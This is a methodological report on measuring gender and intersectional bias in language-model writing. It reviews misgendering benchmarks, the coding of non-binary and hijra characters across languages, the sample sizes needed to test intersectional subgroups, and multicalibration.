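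A model that uses "xe" correctly on request may still never invent a character who uses it. Shan, Diana and Zhou (2025), in *Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index (GIFI)*, had 22 models continue openings such as "My friend is a doctor", and none produced a neopronoun. In the sentences about jobs, Claude 4 Sonnet's pronouns were 72% "she", 26% "he" and 2% "they". Shan and colleagues interpret the rarity of "they" as under-representation of non-binary people, but the openings don't state the friend's gender, so "they" may only leave it unspecified. Under the coding rule above, a higher rate of "they" would not by itself raise the count of non-binary characters.

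Neutral wording can also hide an imbalance between women and men. *Neutrality Bites* (Finkley, Li and Walsh, 2026) collected 23,800 stories from six models about talking animals whose gender the prompt left open. The animal was masculine in 40.6% of the stories and feminine in 2.2%. It had a neutral pronoun, nearly always "it", in 38.2%, and the model avoided pronouns in the other 19%. When people completed almost the same story, 13.4% made the animal feminine. If an evaluator merged everything except "he" and "she" into one category, it would contain 57% of the stories, but hardly any of them could represent non-binary characters.

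Some audits can't count non-binary characters. Chen and colleagues used software to estimate characters' gender from their names, because it was often unclear whom a pronoun referred to and first-person stories had no gendered pronoun for the main character. They excluded names that the software rated between 49% and 51% likely to belong to one gender. This method either counts a non-binary character named Alex as a man or a woman or drops the character from the results.

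Asking for non-binary characters solves the problem that they rarely appear, but not problems with how they are portrayed. In *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust* (2025), ChatGPT consistently used "they" for such characters and mostly named them Alex, Taylor or Jordan. Its descriptions used "resilience" 21 times. In a story about choosing a car, the character's choice reflected their fluid identity. An evaluator who only counted appearances would consider these stories a success, even though none of them shows a non-binary character buying a car for reasons unrelated to gender.

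### Stated pronouns from 2023 to 2025

The MISGENDERED benchmark tests whether models use a person's stated pronouns. Each item gives a person's name and pronouns, followed by a sentence with a gap for a pronoun, such as a request to lend Aamari a book. The researchers filled the gap from each of eleven pronoun sets ("he", "she", "they" and eight neopronouns) and took the option the model rated most probable as its answer. The full test had 3.8 million items.

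The models were small by later standards, from GPT-2 to the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA. In the paper's original version, their average accuracy was 75.9% on "he" and "she", 31.0% on "they" and 7.6% on neopronouns. A revised version gives 34.2% for "they" and 7.7% for neopronouns. Choosing at random among the eleven pronoun sets would be right 9.1% of the time, so the models did slightly worse than chance on neopronouns, probably because these are rare in training text. One large collection of such text had 220 times as many masculine pronouns as forms of "xe".

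Those results are now out of date. In *Do They Understand Them?*, Tang, Ding and colleagues (2025) tested five newer models on an updated version, MISGENDERED+, without giving them worked examples.

| Correct pronoun | he | she | they | xe | Worst neopronoun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 96.3% | 95.2% | 98.2% | 96.1% | 95.3% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 90.2% | 94.1% | 99.1% | 100% | 92.9% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 87.3% | 86.4% | 94.2% | 71.5% | 64.9% |
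| Qwen-Turbo | 88.8% | 88.8% | 64.4% | 55.7% | 49.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 21.0% | 15.7% | 24.0% | 46.5% | 1.2% |

GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet had nearly solved this task by mid-2025, and both companies have since released stronger models. DeepSeek-V3's scores seem unreliable, because a model that writes fluent English can certainly use "he". Its accuracy on "they" rose from 24.0% to 99.7% when the prompt included a few worked examples. Tang and colleagues suggest that it was trained on less English, but a misunderstanding of the answer format seems more likely.

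They also added a reverse task, in which the model reads a sentence such as "Xe cried loudly and often" and chooses between male, female and non-binary. The expected answer is "non-binary", and GPT-4o got 99.9% of the neopronoun items right. Yet Hossain and colleagues warn against inferring gender from pronouns in this way, and the task had no "cannot tell" option. Claude 4 Sonnet got only 41.7% right when a feminine name came with "he", which could show a bias towards names or could be a reasonable response to mixed signals. The task is a useful measure of how strongly a model links pronouns to genders, but a high score doesn't show that the model respects anyone's identity.

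### Two tests of the same model

In *Agree to Disagree?*, Subramonian, Gautam and colleagues (2025) checked whether probability-based and generation-based tests of misgendering give the same results. A probability-based test, such as the original MISGENDERED, compares how likely a model considers different pronouns in the same sentence. In a generation-based test, the model continues a text and is evaluated on the pronouns it writes.

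The study used three datasets. MISGENDERED states a named person's pronouns outright. TANGO uses them in an opening sentence that the model has to continue, for example one about an actor called Casey. RUFF refers to people by their jobs instead of names, and an earlier pronoun shows which one to use. The study tested the pronouns "he", "she", "they" and "xe" on six models, which were two sizes each of Llama 3.1, OLMo 2 and Mixtral.

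To compare the methods fairly, the researchers converted each dataset so that it could test both gap-filling and continuation. They either cut gap-filling items off just before the gap and had the model continue, or filled the gap correctly and had the model continue from the end. For TANGO, they replaced one pronoun in a model-written continuation with a gap.

The two methods conflicted on 20.2% of instances overall and 24.2% of those with "xe". Much of the roughly 80% agreement can come from chance. If a model is right 90% of the time on each of two unrelated tests, the tests will agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%, of items. The researchers therefore also calculated correlations, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means perfect agreement. On MISGENDERED these were close to zero, between −0.05 and 0.18. On TANGO they were between 0.40 and 0.76, perhaps partly because the gaps came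 from the model's own writing.

#### The first-pronoun rule

The generation-based test needs an automatic way to decide whether a continuation misgenders someone. Subramonian and colleagues used an existing rule that takes the first pronoun in the continuation and compares it with the stated one. If there is no pronoun, the rule counts the continuation as correct. These cases from their study show how it goes wrong:

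| Stated pronoun | What the model wrote | First-pronoun rule | Human coders |
|---|---|---|---|
| he | "him", then a claim that the person uses "they", then "she" | correct | misgendering |
| he | nothing about the person's pronouns, then "her" for somebody else | misgendering | no pronoun |
| he | "them" for some things to remember, then "he" for the person | misgendering | correct |
| they | the person's name, over and over | correct | no pronoun |

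Software that links pronouns to characters could prevent some of these errors, but the researchers avoided it because it may not recognise neopronouns. Instead, two of the researchers labelled 2,400 continuations by hand, 50 for each combination of six models, four pronouns and two datasets (MISGENDERED and RUFF). They agreed on 96% of a sample they both labelled. The automatic rule matched their labels less than 96% of the time for many of the models.

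#### Misgendering without a wrong pronoun

The human coders found several problems that a pronoun check would miss, including that models often avoided pronouns by repeating a name or job title. Llama 3.1 70B did this especially often for "xe", though it used the other pronouns correctly. This would be fine for someone who doesn't want pronouns used for them, but a model that writes naturally about men and stiffly about people who use "xe" treats the two groups differently.

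Models also added gendered words without any basis in the prompt. When a prompt said that Elizabeth used "he", one continuation described Elizabeth as a girl. This happened more often with MISGENDERED, which includes names, than with RUFF. It isn't always an error, since some women use "he". An evaluator scoring such words should state the person's gender in the prompt as well as the pronouns.

In another continuation, every "xe" was used correctly, but the story was about a school that taught that there are only two genders. Some models also gave everyone in a scene the same pronoun, so a programmer who used "xe" might have a boss who did too. The researchers didn't count how often this happened, but it is a good reason not to use prompts that already contain a neopronoun to estimate how often models introduce non-binary characters on their own.

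All six models were open models from 2024 or earlier, so their error rates are weak evidence about current chatbots. The disagreement between methods is the more lasting result. Subramonian and colleagues recommend matching the test to the product. For a writing assistant, that means using human coders to evaluate longer generated texts.

### Seven scores in one index

The Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index combines seven scores between 0 and 1 by taking their average and multiplying by 100.

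| Score | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Gender diversity recognition | how evenly the model keeps to the prompt's pronouns, across eleven sets |
| Sentiment neutrality | how little the tone changes when only the pronoun changes |
| Non-toxicity | how little the level of toxicity changes |
| Counterfactual fairness | how often the two continuations have similar meanings |
| Stereotypical association | how evenly pronouns are spread in texts about traits, hobbies and colours |
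| Occupational fairness | the same for 80 jobs |
| Performance equality | how evenly the model solves maths problems across pronouns |

GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and DeepSeek V3 ranked among the highest of the 22 models, while GPT-2, Vicuna and LLaMA 2 ranked poorly. That ordering is plausible, but the index can hide a serious failure. A model with six perfect scores and 0.3 for recognising pronouns has an index of 90, the same as a model that scores 0.9 on everything.

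The individual scores have problems of their own. The first and last both use the formula

score = 1 / (1 + σ/μ)

where μ is the model's average accuracy across the pronoun sets and σ is the standard deviation. A model that gets every pronoun right only 20% of the time has σ = 0 and a perfect score of 1. One that manages 95% on "he", "she" and "they" and 75% on the eight neopronouns scores 0.90, although it is far better for everyone.

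The scores for stereotypes and jobs compare the model's pronoun use with an equal share for each pronoun set. Shan and colleagues exclude "they" because its frequency would skew the results, which leaves "he", "she" and eight neopronouns. A model that splits evenly between "he" and "she" scores 0.6. To score 1, it would have to use neopronouns for eight friends out of ten, which few people would choose as a reference distribution. Using "they" more often would not improve the score.

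Scores also depend on the task. GPT-4o kept to the prompt's pronouns 73% of the time in Shan and colleagues' continuations, but it scored above 95% on every pronoun when Tang and colleagues had it fill gaps. Almost half of Gemini 1.5 Pro's continuations had no pronoun, which lowered its accuracy here, although the first-pronoun rule would have counted those texts as correct. An evaluator who uses the index should therefore publish all seven scores, the accuracy for each pronoun and the share of texts without one.

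### Languages that mark gender differently

A coding rule based on English pronouns doesn't work for languages that mark gender elsewhere. In Spanish, nouns and adjectives usually have masculine or feminine endings, so it is hard to write a long story without giving a character a gender. The endings can also mislead a coder. *Persona* ("person") is feminine even when the person is a man, and a group of ten women and one man takes the masculine plural. Hindi uses the same pronouns for "he" and "she" but marks gender in many verb forms.

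Turkish, Finnish and Indonesian use one pronoun for both "he" and "she" and have no gendered verb endings. In these languages, a coder will label many characters "unspecified" because of the grammar, so those labels are not evidence that the model is inclusive. The coder must rely more on names and words such as "mother" to identify gender.

*A Multilingual, Culture-First Approach to Addressing Misgendering in LLM Applications* (Sitaram, de Wynter and colleagues, 2025) presents instructions for avoiding misgendering in 42 languages and dialects, written with advice from native speakers. The researchers tested many of these instructions by having GPT-4o summarise invented meetings. Some participants had a stated gender, such as non-binary or genderfluid, and others had none. Native speakers then recorded "gender mistakes", where the summary contradicted a participant's stated gender, separately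 from "gender assumptions", where it gave a gender to a participant who had none stated.

With the instructions, the share of summaries containing a mistake fell from 26% to 14%, and the share containing an assumption fell from 70% to 24%. Assumptions became less common in 96% of the languages, but mistakes did so in only 54%, and they rose slightly in Spanish, Hungarian, Russian and Ukrainian. A single misgendering rate would have hidden this difference. Using a model as the judge would have been unreliable, because GPT-4o's labels for mistakes barely agreed with those of native speakers (a kappa of 0.14).

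The speakers also disagreed about what counts as good neutral language. Some Germans favoured an asterisk, as in *Kolleg\*innen* for colleagues of all genders, while others objected because the body that regulates German spelling had not accepted it. One Russian speaker found plural pronouns for a single person very unnatural. A coder should therefore not treat the lack of such forms as evidence of exclusion.

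People who read the original language should code the stories. Translating every story into English first would make coding simpler, but it can change the result. *'Since Lawyers are Males..'* (2024), a study of gender bias in Hindi text, warns that a model may translate gender-neutral Bengali job titles with "he" for stereotypically male jobs and "she" for female ones. The coder would then be counting stereotypes that the translation introduced. Translation from English has similar problems. In *FairTranslate* (2025), a small model, Gemma 2 2B, turned singular "they" into a French plural more than 80% of the time when the pronoun came long after the job title it referred to. When the prompt explained the grammar, the model used the singular in short sentences, but often as *il* ("he") or *elle* ("she"). It chose the neutral *iel* more often when the prompt added a moral reason.

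### Categories that "non-binary" doesn't translate

Hijras are a South Asian community with their own households, teachers and rituals, such as blessing newborns. Some describe themselves as women, and others as a third gender, which India's Supreme Court recognised in 2014. "Non-binary" is a poor translation because it describes an individual's gender but not membership of this community, and many hijras would not use the word. Verb forms are also an unreliable guide, because Hindi-speaking hijras may use feminine forms in one setting and masculine ones in another. A coder who relied on them could record the same character as a woman in one passage and a man in another.

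None of the 42 languages in Sitaram and colleagues' study is South Asian. Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that MISGENDERED follows a Western idea of gender and mention the Bugis people of Indonesia, who recognise five genders. An Indonesian story would use the same pronoun for all five, so a coder would need the story to name the category, such as *bissu*, or describe it clearly.

The coder should record the term that the story uses and give hijras their own row in the results. A second total can combine them with transgender and non-binary characters for comparisons between countries. The search must also include other names for hijras, such as *kinnar* in Hindi and *khwaja sira* in Pakistan. Hijra readers should check a sample of the labels, because "hijra" is also used as an insult, so a story may contain the word but have no hijra character.

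## Intersectional subgroups and the sample sizes they need

A model can treat both Dalits and women fairly on average while treating Dalit women badly. To detect this, an evaluator has to look at intersectional subgroups, which are groups defined by two or more traits together. But each added trait multiplies the number of groups and leaves fewer texts for each.

### What single-trait averages hide

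Crenshaw (1989), in *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex*, discusses a suit that five Black women brought against General Motors. The company had hired no Black women before 1964, and all those it hired after 1970 lost their jobs in a later layoff based on seniority. The court saw no sex discrimination because General Motors had hired white women before 1964. It dismissed the race claim and recommended joining it to another race suit against the company. It refused to consider race and sex in combination, and warned against new protected classes "governed only by the mathematical principles of permutation and combination".

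The General Motors plaintiffs lost because the court would not consider Black women separately. In *Moore v Hughes Helicopters*, the court limited Moore, a Black woman, to statistics about Black women, but the sample was too small to prove discrimination. Promoting just two Black women would have brought the group up to its expected share of supervisors.

The same thing can happen with generated text. Suppose a model writes equal numbers of stories about four groups, and an evaluator records how many contain a harmful portrayal:

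| Harmful portrayals | Men | Women | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black characters | 10% | 30% | 20% |
| White characters | 30% | 10% | 20% |
| Average | 20% | 20% | |

An evaluator can find the same 20% rate for Black and white characters, and for women and men, even when the rate for Black women is three times the rate for Black men or white women. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, call this pattern fairness gerrymandering, after the practice of drawing electoral districts to favour one party. Their example is a classifier that accepts only Black men and white women, and so accepts half of each race and half of each sex.

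In real results, the average for a group can mislead about its subgroups. *Characterizing Intersectional Group Fairness with Worst-Case Comparisons* (Ghosh, Genuit and Reagan, 2021) examined a model that predicts whether law students pass the bar exam. Among students who passed, the model had wrongly predicted failure for 0.6% of women and 1.7% of men, so it appears to favor women. But the figure was 3.9% for Black women, compared with 1.5% for white men.

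Zhong, Teku and Tandon (2025), in *Prompt Fairness*, had one language model rephrase requests in the style of Black women, Black men, white women or white men, and another model answer them. Accuracy was 60% for requests in the style of Black women, 75% for Black men and 70% for both white groups. With equal numbers in each group, the race gap is 2.5 points and the gender gap is 7.5, but Black women trail Black men by 15. The researchers give no margins of error, and a model's imitation is a doubtful guide to how Black women write, so the results are better evidence that averages can hide gaps between subgroups than of how real users fare.

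### From four groups to 2,592

With *k* two-valued traits there are 2ᵏ combinations, and most traits have more than two values. Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024), in *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, give a European example with three two-valued traits, three genders, nine ethnic backgrounds and twelve nationalities or localities:

2³ × 3 × 9 × 12 = 2,592 subgroups

That leaves out age. The Indian list for a writing assistant, with three genders, eight religious groups, four legal caste categories and ten regions, would produce 960 subgroups. Muslims and Christians can't legally belong to a Scheduled Caste, but removing those combinations eliminates only 60 subgroups.

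How many texts each group needs depends on the smallest gap the evaluator wants to detect. To compare two groups with *n* texts each,

*n* = (*z*₁ + *z*₂)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / *d*²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the groups' true rates and *d* is the gap between them. Setting *z*₁ to 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and setting *z*₂ to 0.84 gives the test 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real gap of that size. Near 50%, each *p*(1 − *p*) is about 0.25, so a 5-point gap takes

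*n* = 2.8² × 0.5 / 0.05² ≈ 1,570 texts per group

Testing all 2,592 subgroups would take about 4 million texts. Even with that many texts, testing each subgroup at the 5% level would produce about 130 false alarms if the model treated everyone alike. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests, which raises *z*₁ to 4.27.

| Gap, near 50% | Texts per group | All 2,592 groups | Per group, corrected | All groups, corrected |
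|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 1,570 | 4.1 million | 5,230 | 13.6 million |
| 10 points | 390 | 1.0 million | 1,310 | 3.4 million |
| 20 points | 100 | 250,000 | 330 | 850,000 |

Halving the gap to be detected quadruples the number of texts needed, so the choice of gap matters more than the correction does. Distinguishing a rate of 10% from one of 30%, as in the table of harmful portrayals, takes only about 60 texts per group, so evaluators who look for severe gerrymandering can find it with few texts. Comparing each group with everyone else combined, instead of with one other group of the same size, also roughly halves the number needed, because the combined rate has almost no sampling error.

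To test whether Black women fare worse than the race and gender gaps together would predict, the evaluator compares the gender gap among Black characters with the gender gap among white ones. This comparison involves four uncertain rates instead of two, so detecting a 5-point difference takes about 3,140 texts in each of the four groups.

### When the evaluator can make more data

An auditor of hospital records can't add patients to a small subgroup. In *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024) drew a sample of 5,000 people with diabetes that included 620 women over 80, only six of whom were Hispanic. But an evaluator who signals the group in the prompt can generate as many letters for Dalit women as for Brahmin men, within the budget. Four million texts is eight times as many as Shieh and colleagues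 collected for their study of omission and subordination.

The number of letters can overstate the evidence, because letters from the same prompt resemble each other. If each prompt yields *m* letters whose outcomes have a correlation of ρ, the required number of letters grows by a factor of 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ. With 20 letters per prompt and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 2.9, and 1,570 letters become about 4,550. Using the same prompts for every group offsets part of this increase, since a prompt that produces weak letters for one group tends to do so for the others. Adding new prompts helps more than generating extra letters per prompt.

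Some replies also can't be used to compare subgroups. Boufaied, de Souza Santos and Barcomb (2026), in *Intersectional Fairness in Large Language Models*, gave six models BBQ questions that combine race with gender or with class. When the question lacked the necessary information, the models mostly gave the correct answer, "unknown", which left few other answers for comparing subgroups. The sample size in a power calculation is therefore the number of usable texts. Human labelling limits samples further, since even 100 hand-labelled texts for each of 2,592 groups would require 259,200 labels.

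Open prompts are much less efficient. If a group appears once in 1,000 stories, an evaluator needs about 100,000 stories to get 100 examples, and 1.57 million to get 1,570. In the smaller sample, a labeller with 99% specificity will wrongly flag about 1,000 of the 99,900 stories without the group. At most one flagged story in eleven is then genuine, and somebody has to read all 1,100 or so to pick those out. The evaluator can avoid this by naming the group in the prompt, but only when studying how the model treats the group. Even then, a model may write differently about a Dalit woman when the prompt specifies one.

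### Weighting a gap by group size

Kearns and colleagues wanted a standard that would cover a vast number of overlapping groups, an aim they share with multicalibration, without making impossible demands about tiny ones. They multiply each group's gap by its share of the population:

group's share × |group's rate − overall rate| ≤ γ

With a tolerance γ of 0.01, a group's rate may differ from the overall rate by up to 2 points if the group makes up half the population, and by up to 20 points if it makes up 5%. The allowed gap is larger for smaller groups because nobody can estimate a tiny group's rate precisely.

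Himmelreich and colleagues object that this lowers the standard for small groups, which often include the people whom fairness tests are meant to protect. A group ten times smaller is allowed to be ten times further from the average, and a group below 1% of the population has no protection when γ is 0.01. In a prompt experiment with 2,592 groups of equal size, each group has a share of about 0.04%, so every model would pass at that threshold.

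They also object that the weighting discourages people from collecting data. In their example, a model is 15% accurate for one group and 85% accurate overall, a gap of 0.7. If the group is 1% of the data, its score is 0.7 × 0.01 = 0.007. If more data is collected and the group reaches 20%, the score becomes 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14, and the model looks far less fair. The paper mistakenly prints 0.014, which makes the increase look twofold instead of twentyfold. The example also keeps overall accuracy at 85%, although the larger group would lower it. Accounting for that gives a score of about 0.11.

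The objection about standards is the stronger of the two. Kearns and colleagues define a group's share by the population, so an auditor can collect extra data on a small group without changing its weight. But the extra data doesn't remove the lower standard for small groups, which follows from the definition. Uncertainty about a small group is a good reason to report a wide interval, but not to tolerate a larger gap.

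### Two tests for a minimum standard

Himmelreich and colleagues suggest requiring the same minimum performance, *c*, for every group. For a group with *n* texts and a success rate of *m*, they calculate a margin of

1.64 × √(*m*(1 − *m*)/*n*)

Their optimist's test treats the model as fair unless *m* plus the margin is below *c* for some group. Their pessimist's test treats the model as unfair unless *m* minus the margin is above *c* for every group.

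Suppose recruiters must find at least 70% of a writing assistant's cover letters good enough. Under a lenient test, the assistant passes if the upper end of the margin of error reaches 70%. Under a strict test, the lower end must reach 70%. If recruiters approve 15 of 25 letters for Dalit women, the rate is 60% and the margin is 16 points, so the upper end is 76% and the assistant passes the lenient test. If they approve 600 of 1,000, the rate is the same but the margin shrinks to 2.5 points, and the assistant fails. If they approve 20 of 25, the rate is 80% and the margin is 13 points, so the lower end is 67% and the assistant fails the strict test. It would pass with 80 of 100 because the margin would be smaller.

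The optimist's test therefore rewards a company for stopping at 25 letters. Himmelreich and colleagues recognise this risk, but in their experiments on 18 datasets the optimist's score tended to rise as they added data. This result is only partly reassuring because they also trained the models on the added data, whereas extra test letters do not improve a finished writing assistant.

The pessimist's test gives companies a reason to collect more data, but when there are many groups, many can fail by chance. If the true approval rate were 80% for all 2,592 groups and recruiters read 100 letters for each, each group would have a 19% chance of failing, and about 490 would fail. With 500 letters each, probably none would. For an assistant used in hiring, the pessimist's test on a short list of groups seems the better choice. The evaluator still has to compare the groups directly, because approval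 rates of 75% for Dalit women and 99% for Brahmin men could both clear the minimum.

### Borrowing strength and searching for the worst-off group

A hierarchical model uses information from all the groups to estimate each one. It pulls every group's rate towards the overall rate, and pulls harder when the group has few texts. A simple version is

estimate = overall rate + *w* × (group's rate − overall rate), with *w* = τ² / (τ² + σ²/*n*)

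where τ is the typical spread of true rates between groups and σ² is the variance for a single text. Suppose 20% of all stories contain a harmful portrayal, and true rates typically differ from that by 5 points. A group with harmful portrayals in 5 of its 10 stories gets an estimate of 24%. With 500 out of 1,000, the estimate is 48%.

Herlihy and colleagues estimate results for each group with a regression that also uses data from groups sharing a trait with it, such as other women or other Hispanic patients. For groups of up to 25 patients, its estimates were much closer to the truth than those made for each group separately, and its intervals were up to 20% narrower. That gain is equivalent to having about 50% more data, which is still too little for a group of six. Pooling also makes the pattern that Crenshaw describes harder to detect. If one small group is treated far worse than the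 groups it shares traits with, the pooled estimate will leave out much of the difference until there is more data. Evaluators should report the raw count beside the pooled estimate.

Another approach is to look for the group that fares worst. Ghosh and colleagues divide the lowest group rate by the highest, so that 1 means equality. With many small groups, this ratio mostly reflects noise. If all 2,592 groups had a true rate of 20% and 100 texts each, the observed rates would range from about 8% to 34%, giving a ratio below 0.25 instead of 1.

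Kearns and colleagues train an algorithm to predict the outcome from the protected traits, which reveals groups with unusual rates without listing every group. Under standard assumptions, they prove that no fast method is guaranteed to find the worst group in every case, though ordinary learning algorithms did well on their data. The search has to be limited to groups with a simple description, because otherwise it could always pick out the people the model got wrong and report them as a mistreated group.

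For generated text, a two-stage search can reduce the number of texts needed from 4 million to about 290,000. The evaluator could generate 100 texts for each of the 2,592 groups, pick the 20 groups with the worst results, and generate 1,570 new texts for each of those. If rates are near 50% and most groups have no gap, a group that is 20 points worse off has about a 95% chance of reaching the second stage. A group that is 5 points worse off has only about an 8% chance, so the search misses most small gaps.

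### Cells in a table and structures of power

Critics of this approach argue that intersectionality concerns the laws, institutions and habits that oppress some people, and that dividing data into finer subgroups misses the point. Crenshaw wrote that including Black women "within an already established analytical structure" would not solve the problem. Ovalle, Subramonian and colleagues (2023), in *Factoring the Matrix of Domination*, reviewed 30 papers on AI fairness and found that researchers overwhelmingly reduced intersectionality to metrics for demographic subgroups. The researchers seldom discussed social context, and when they mentioned power, they mostly meant power within AI development. Mirsch (2025), in *Toward Substantive Intersectional Algorithmic Fairness*, adds that the right decision is sometimes not to deploy a system, which nobody could conclude from equal rates across subgroups.

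*Unfairness in AI* (2022), a post on the Blog of the APA, describes a related dilemma from the philosopher Youjin Kong's work. Requiring parity for every combination of traits means splitting groups until each person is a group of one, but stopping earlier leaves room for gerrymandering.

The critics are right that evaluators should use knowledge of who has faced distinctive mistreatment to choose which of the 2,592 subgroups to examine, since arithmetic alone can't determine that choice. This knowledge gives a reason to examine Dalit women without dividing them further by handedness, though it can't guarantee that a further split would reveal nothing. The critics are also right that the choice of outcome matters. Crenshaw notes that the stereotype of women as passive and dependent doesn't describe how Americans see Black women. A coder who measured sexism by counting passive heroines might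 rate stories about Black women as the least sexist, and adding more stories would only make that mistaken estimate more precise. Black women should therefore help decide what counts as a harmful portrayal of them.

The table is still useful. The General Motors case relied on the fact that the company hired no Black women before 1964, which is a count in one cell of a table. Ovalle and colleagues say they do not reject subgroup fairness, and Boufaied and colleagues describe their own subgroup comparisons as a narrow part of intersectionality. A gap between subgroups can show that a model treats people unequally, but it does not explain why.

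### When to merge, drop or report a group as unmeasured

The evaluator should choose the groups and the smallest gap that matters before generating any text, because merging groups after seeing the results can hide a bad result.

If the prompt can signal a small group, the evaluator should generate more text for that group and keep it separate. If not, the evaluator can reasonably merge it with a group that differs in the trait that matters least for the harm being measured. For example, merging Dalit women from Bihar with Dalit women from Jharkhand preserves caste and gender. The evaluator should not combine all small groups under "other", a practice that Ghosh and colleagues and Herlihy and colleagues both criticise because it mixes people with little in common. The merged group's name should make clear who is in it, and the report should give the count for each original group.

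Dropping a group is justified when the combination can't exist or is irrelevant to how people use the product. Rarity alone is a poor reason to drop one. New York's rule lets auditors leave out categories below 2% of the data. In an audit of a million applicants, such a category could contain nearly 20,000 people, which is more than enough to measure. Evaluators should base the decision on the number of texts for a group, not its share of the data.

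An important group with too few texts should be listed in the results as "unmeasured", with its count, its interval and the smallest gap the test had an 80% chance of detecting. When the comparison group is large and rates are near 50%, that gap is about 2.8 × √(0.25/*n*), or 22 percentage points for a group of 40 texts. Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, calculate when a group is too small for any result to count as evidence. If half of all outcomes are unfavourable, a group of ten needs at least nine unfavourable outcomes before their test shows a disadvantage. If 90% are unfavourable, the group needs at least 35 members, all with unfavourable outcomes. For small groups above that limit, they use Bayesian intervals, as Foulds, Islam and colleagues (2018) do for sparse data in *Bayesian Modeling of Intersectional Fairness*.

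If a group never appears in *n* independent stories, the upper 95% confidence limit on its share is about 3/*n*. An evaluator who finds no Dalit women in 3,000 stories can report that they probably make up less than about 0.1% of the model's main characters, and that the model's treatment of them is unmeasured.

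## Calibration guarantees across overlapping groups

Measuring 2,592 subgroups one at a time takes millions of texts. Researchers who study predictions instead correct a predictor until it is accurate in every group on a list, however much the groups overlap, and they prove that the corrections end. The proofs concern predictions that turn out right or wrong. To use them on generated text, an evaluator must either find something about the text that can be right or wrong, or change what the proof is about.

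### Calibration, multiaccuracy and multicalibration

A predictor gives each case *x* a score *f*(*x*) between 0 and 1, its estimate of the chance that an outcome *y* will be 1 and not 0. The case might be a loan applicant, and the outcome whether the applicant repays. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, built up from ordinary calibration to a much stronger requirement. With E for an average and α for a small tolerance, the main definitions are:

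- Calibration: E[*y* | *f*(*x*) = *v*] = *v* for every score *v*.
- Multiaccuracy: |E[*f*(*x*) − *y* | *g*ₐ(*x*) = 1]| ≤ α for every group *a* on the list.
- Multicalibration: |E[*v* − *y* | *f*(*x*) = *v*, *g*ₐ(*x*) = 1]| ≤ α for every group *a* and every score *v*.

If a lender's scores are calibrated, 70% of all applicants who score 0.7 repay. But the rate could still be 80% among those from one group and 60% among those from another. Multiaccuracy requires a group's average score to match its repayment rate, but it allows errors that cancel within the group. Suppose a group has 200 applicants, half with a score of 0.9 and half with 0.5, and 70% of each half repay. The average score and the repayment rate are both 0.7, so the scores are multiaccurate for this group. They are not multicalibrated, because the scores of 0.9 are too high and those of 0.5 are too low.

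Multicalibration guarantees calibrated scores only for the groups on a specified list. If 20% of a poor community repay their loans, a lender can give everyone there a score of 0.2. The scores are then calibrated for the community as a whole, but the lender refuses all the members who would have repaid. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues therefore want a very long list, which would include those members as a group if the data can identify them.

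Multicalibration doesn't require groups to receive similar scores. In one example, researchers describe a forecaster who gives a wet city an 80% chance of rain each day and a dry city 20%, and it rains on those shares of days. The wet city's mayor complains that the forecast was too high on the days that turned out sunny. The researchers see no unfairness, because nobody could have known in advance which days those would be. Equalized odds would count the forecast as unequal, because it compares cases with the same true outcome, and sunny days had an 80% forecast of rain in one city and 20% in the other.

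### How the repair works

The basic algorithm for multiaccuracy has three steps:

1. For each group on the list, compare the average score with the average outcome.
2. If they differ by more than the tolerance in some group, shift the scores of everyone in that group by the difference.
3. Check all the groups again, and stop when none is out by more than the tolerance.

The last step is necessary because shifting one group's scores also changes the scores of any group that shares members with it. Suppose groups A and B overlap, with equal numbers of people in A only, in both, and in B only. Their true rates are 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9, so the average is 0.45 in group A and 0.75 in group B. Everyone starts with a score of 0.5.

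| | A only | Both | B only |
|---|---|---|---|
| True rate | 0.300 | 0.600 | 0.900 |
| Starting score | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Raise B by 0.25 | 0.500 | 0.750 | 0.750 |
| Lower A by 0.175 | 0.325 | 0.575 | 0.750 |
| Raise B by 0.0875 | 0.325 | 0.663 | 0.838 |
| Lower A by 0.044 | 0.281 | 0.619 | 0.838 |
| After many more repairs | 0.267 | 0.633 | 0.867 |

From the second repair on, each shift is half the size of the one before, so the scores converge. The average score is then 0.45 in group A and 0.75 in group B, which match the groups' true rates. But people who belong to both groups have a score of 0.633 when their true rate is 0.6, and no further repair of A or B will change that. If the evaluator adds the intersection as a third group, the only scores with the correct average in all three groups are the true rates.

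Multicalibration would have detected this error without the extra group, because its repairs apply to one score value at a time within a group, and the people in both groups happen to have a score of their own. It would not detect the differences in the previous section's table of harmful portrayals, where the rate was 30% for Black women and white men and 10% for Black men and white women. A predictor that gives every story a 20% chance of a harmful portrayal is perfectly multicalibrated for women, men, Black characters and white characters, but it is wrong by ten points for all four combinations of race and gender. An evaluator who cares about Black women therefore has to list them as a separate group.

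The repairs end because each one makes the predictor more accurate. Shifting the predictions for a slice that contains a share *p* of the cases by the slice's average error Δ lowers the mean squared error by *p*Δ², and that error can't fall below zero. In the example, the mean squared distance from the true rates drops from 0.07 to about 0.001. *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues, 2024) gives a version for multicalibration that stops after fewer than 4/α² rounds, or 40,000 if α is 0.01. Unlike many other definitions of fairness, this one therefore doesn't require giving up accuracy.

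This guarantee requires more data. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that a certain sample size is enough, and it grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups. It depends much more on the size of the smallest group, and is about 32 times larger if that group is ten times rarer. The running time grows in proportion to the number of groups. They also show that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, any algorithm must slow down substantially as the number of groups grows, unless the groups or the outcomes have some helpful structure.

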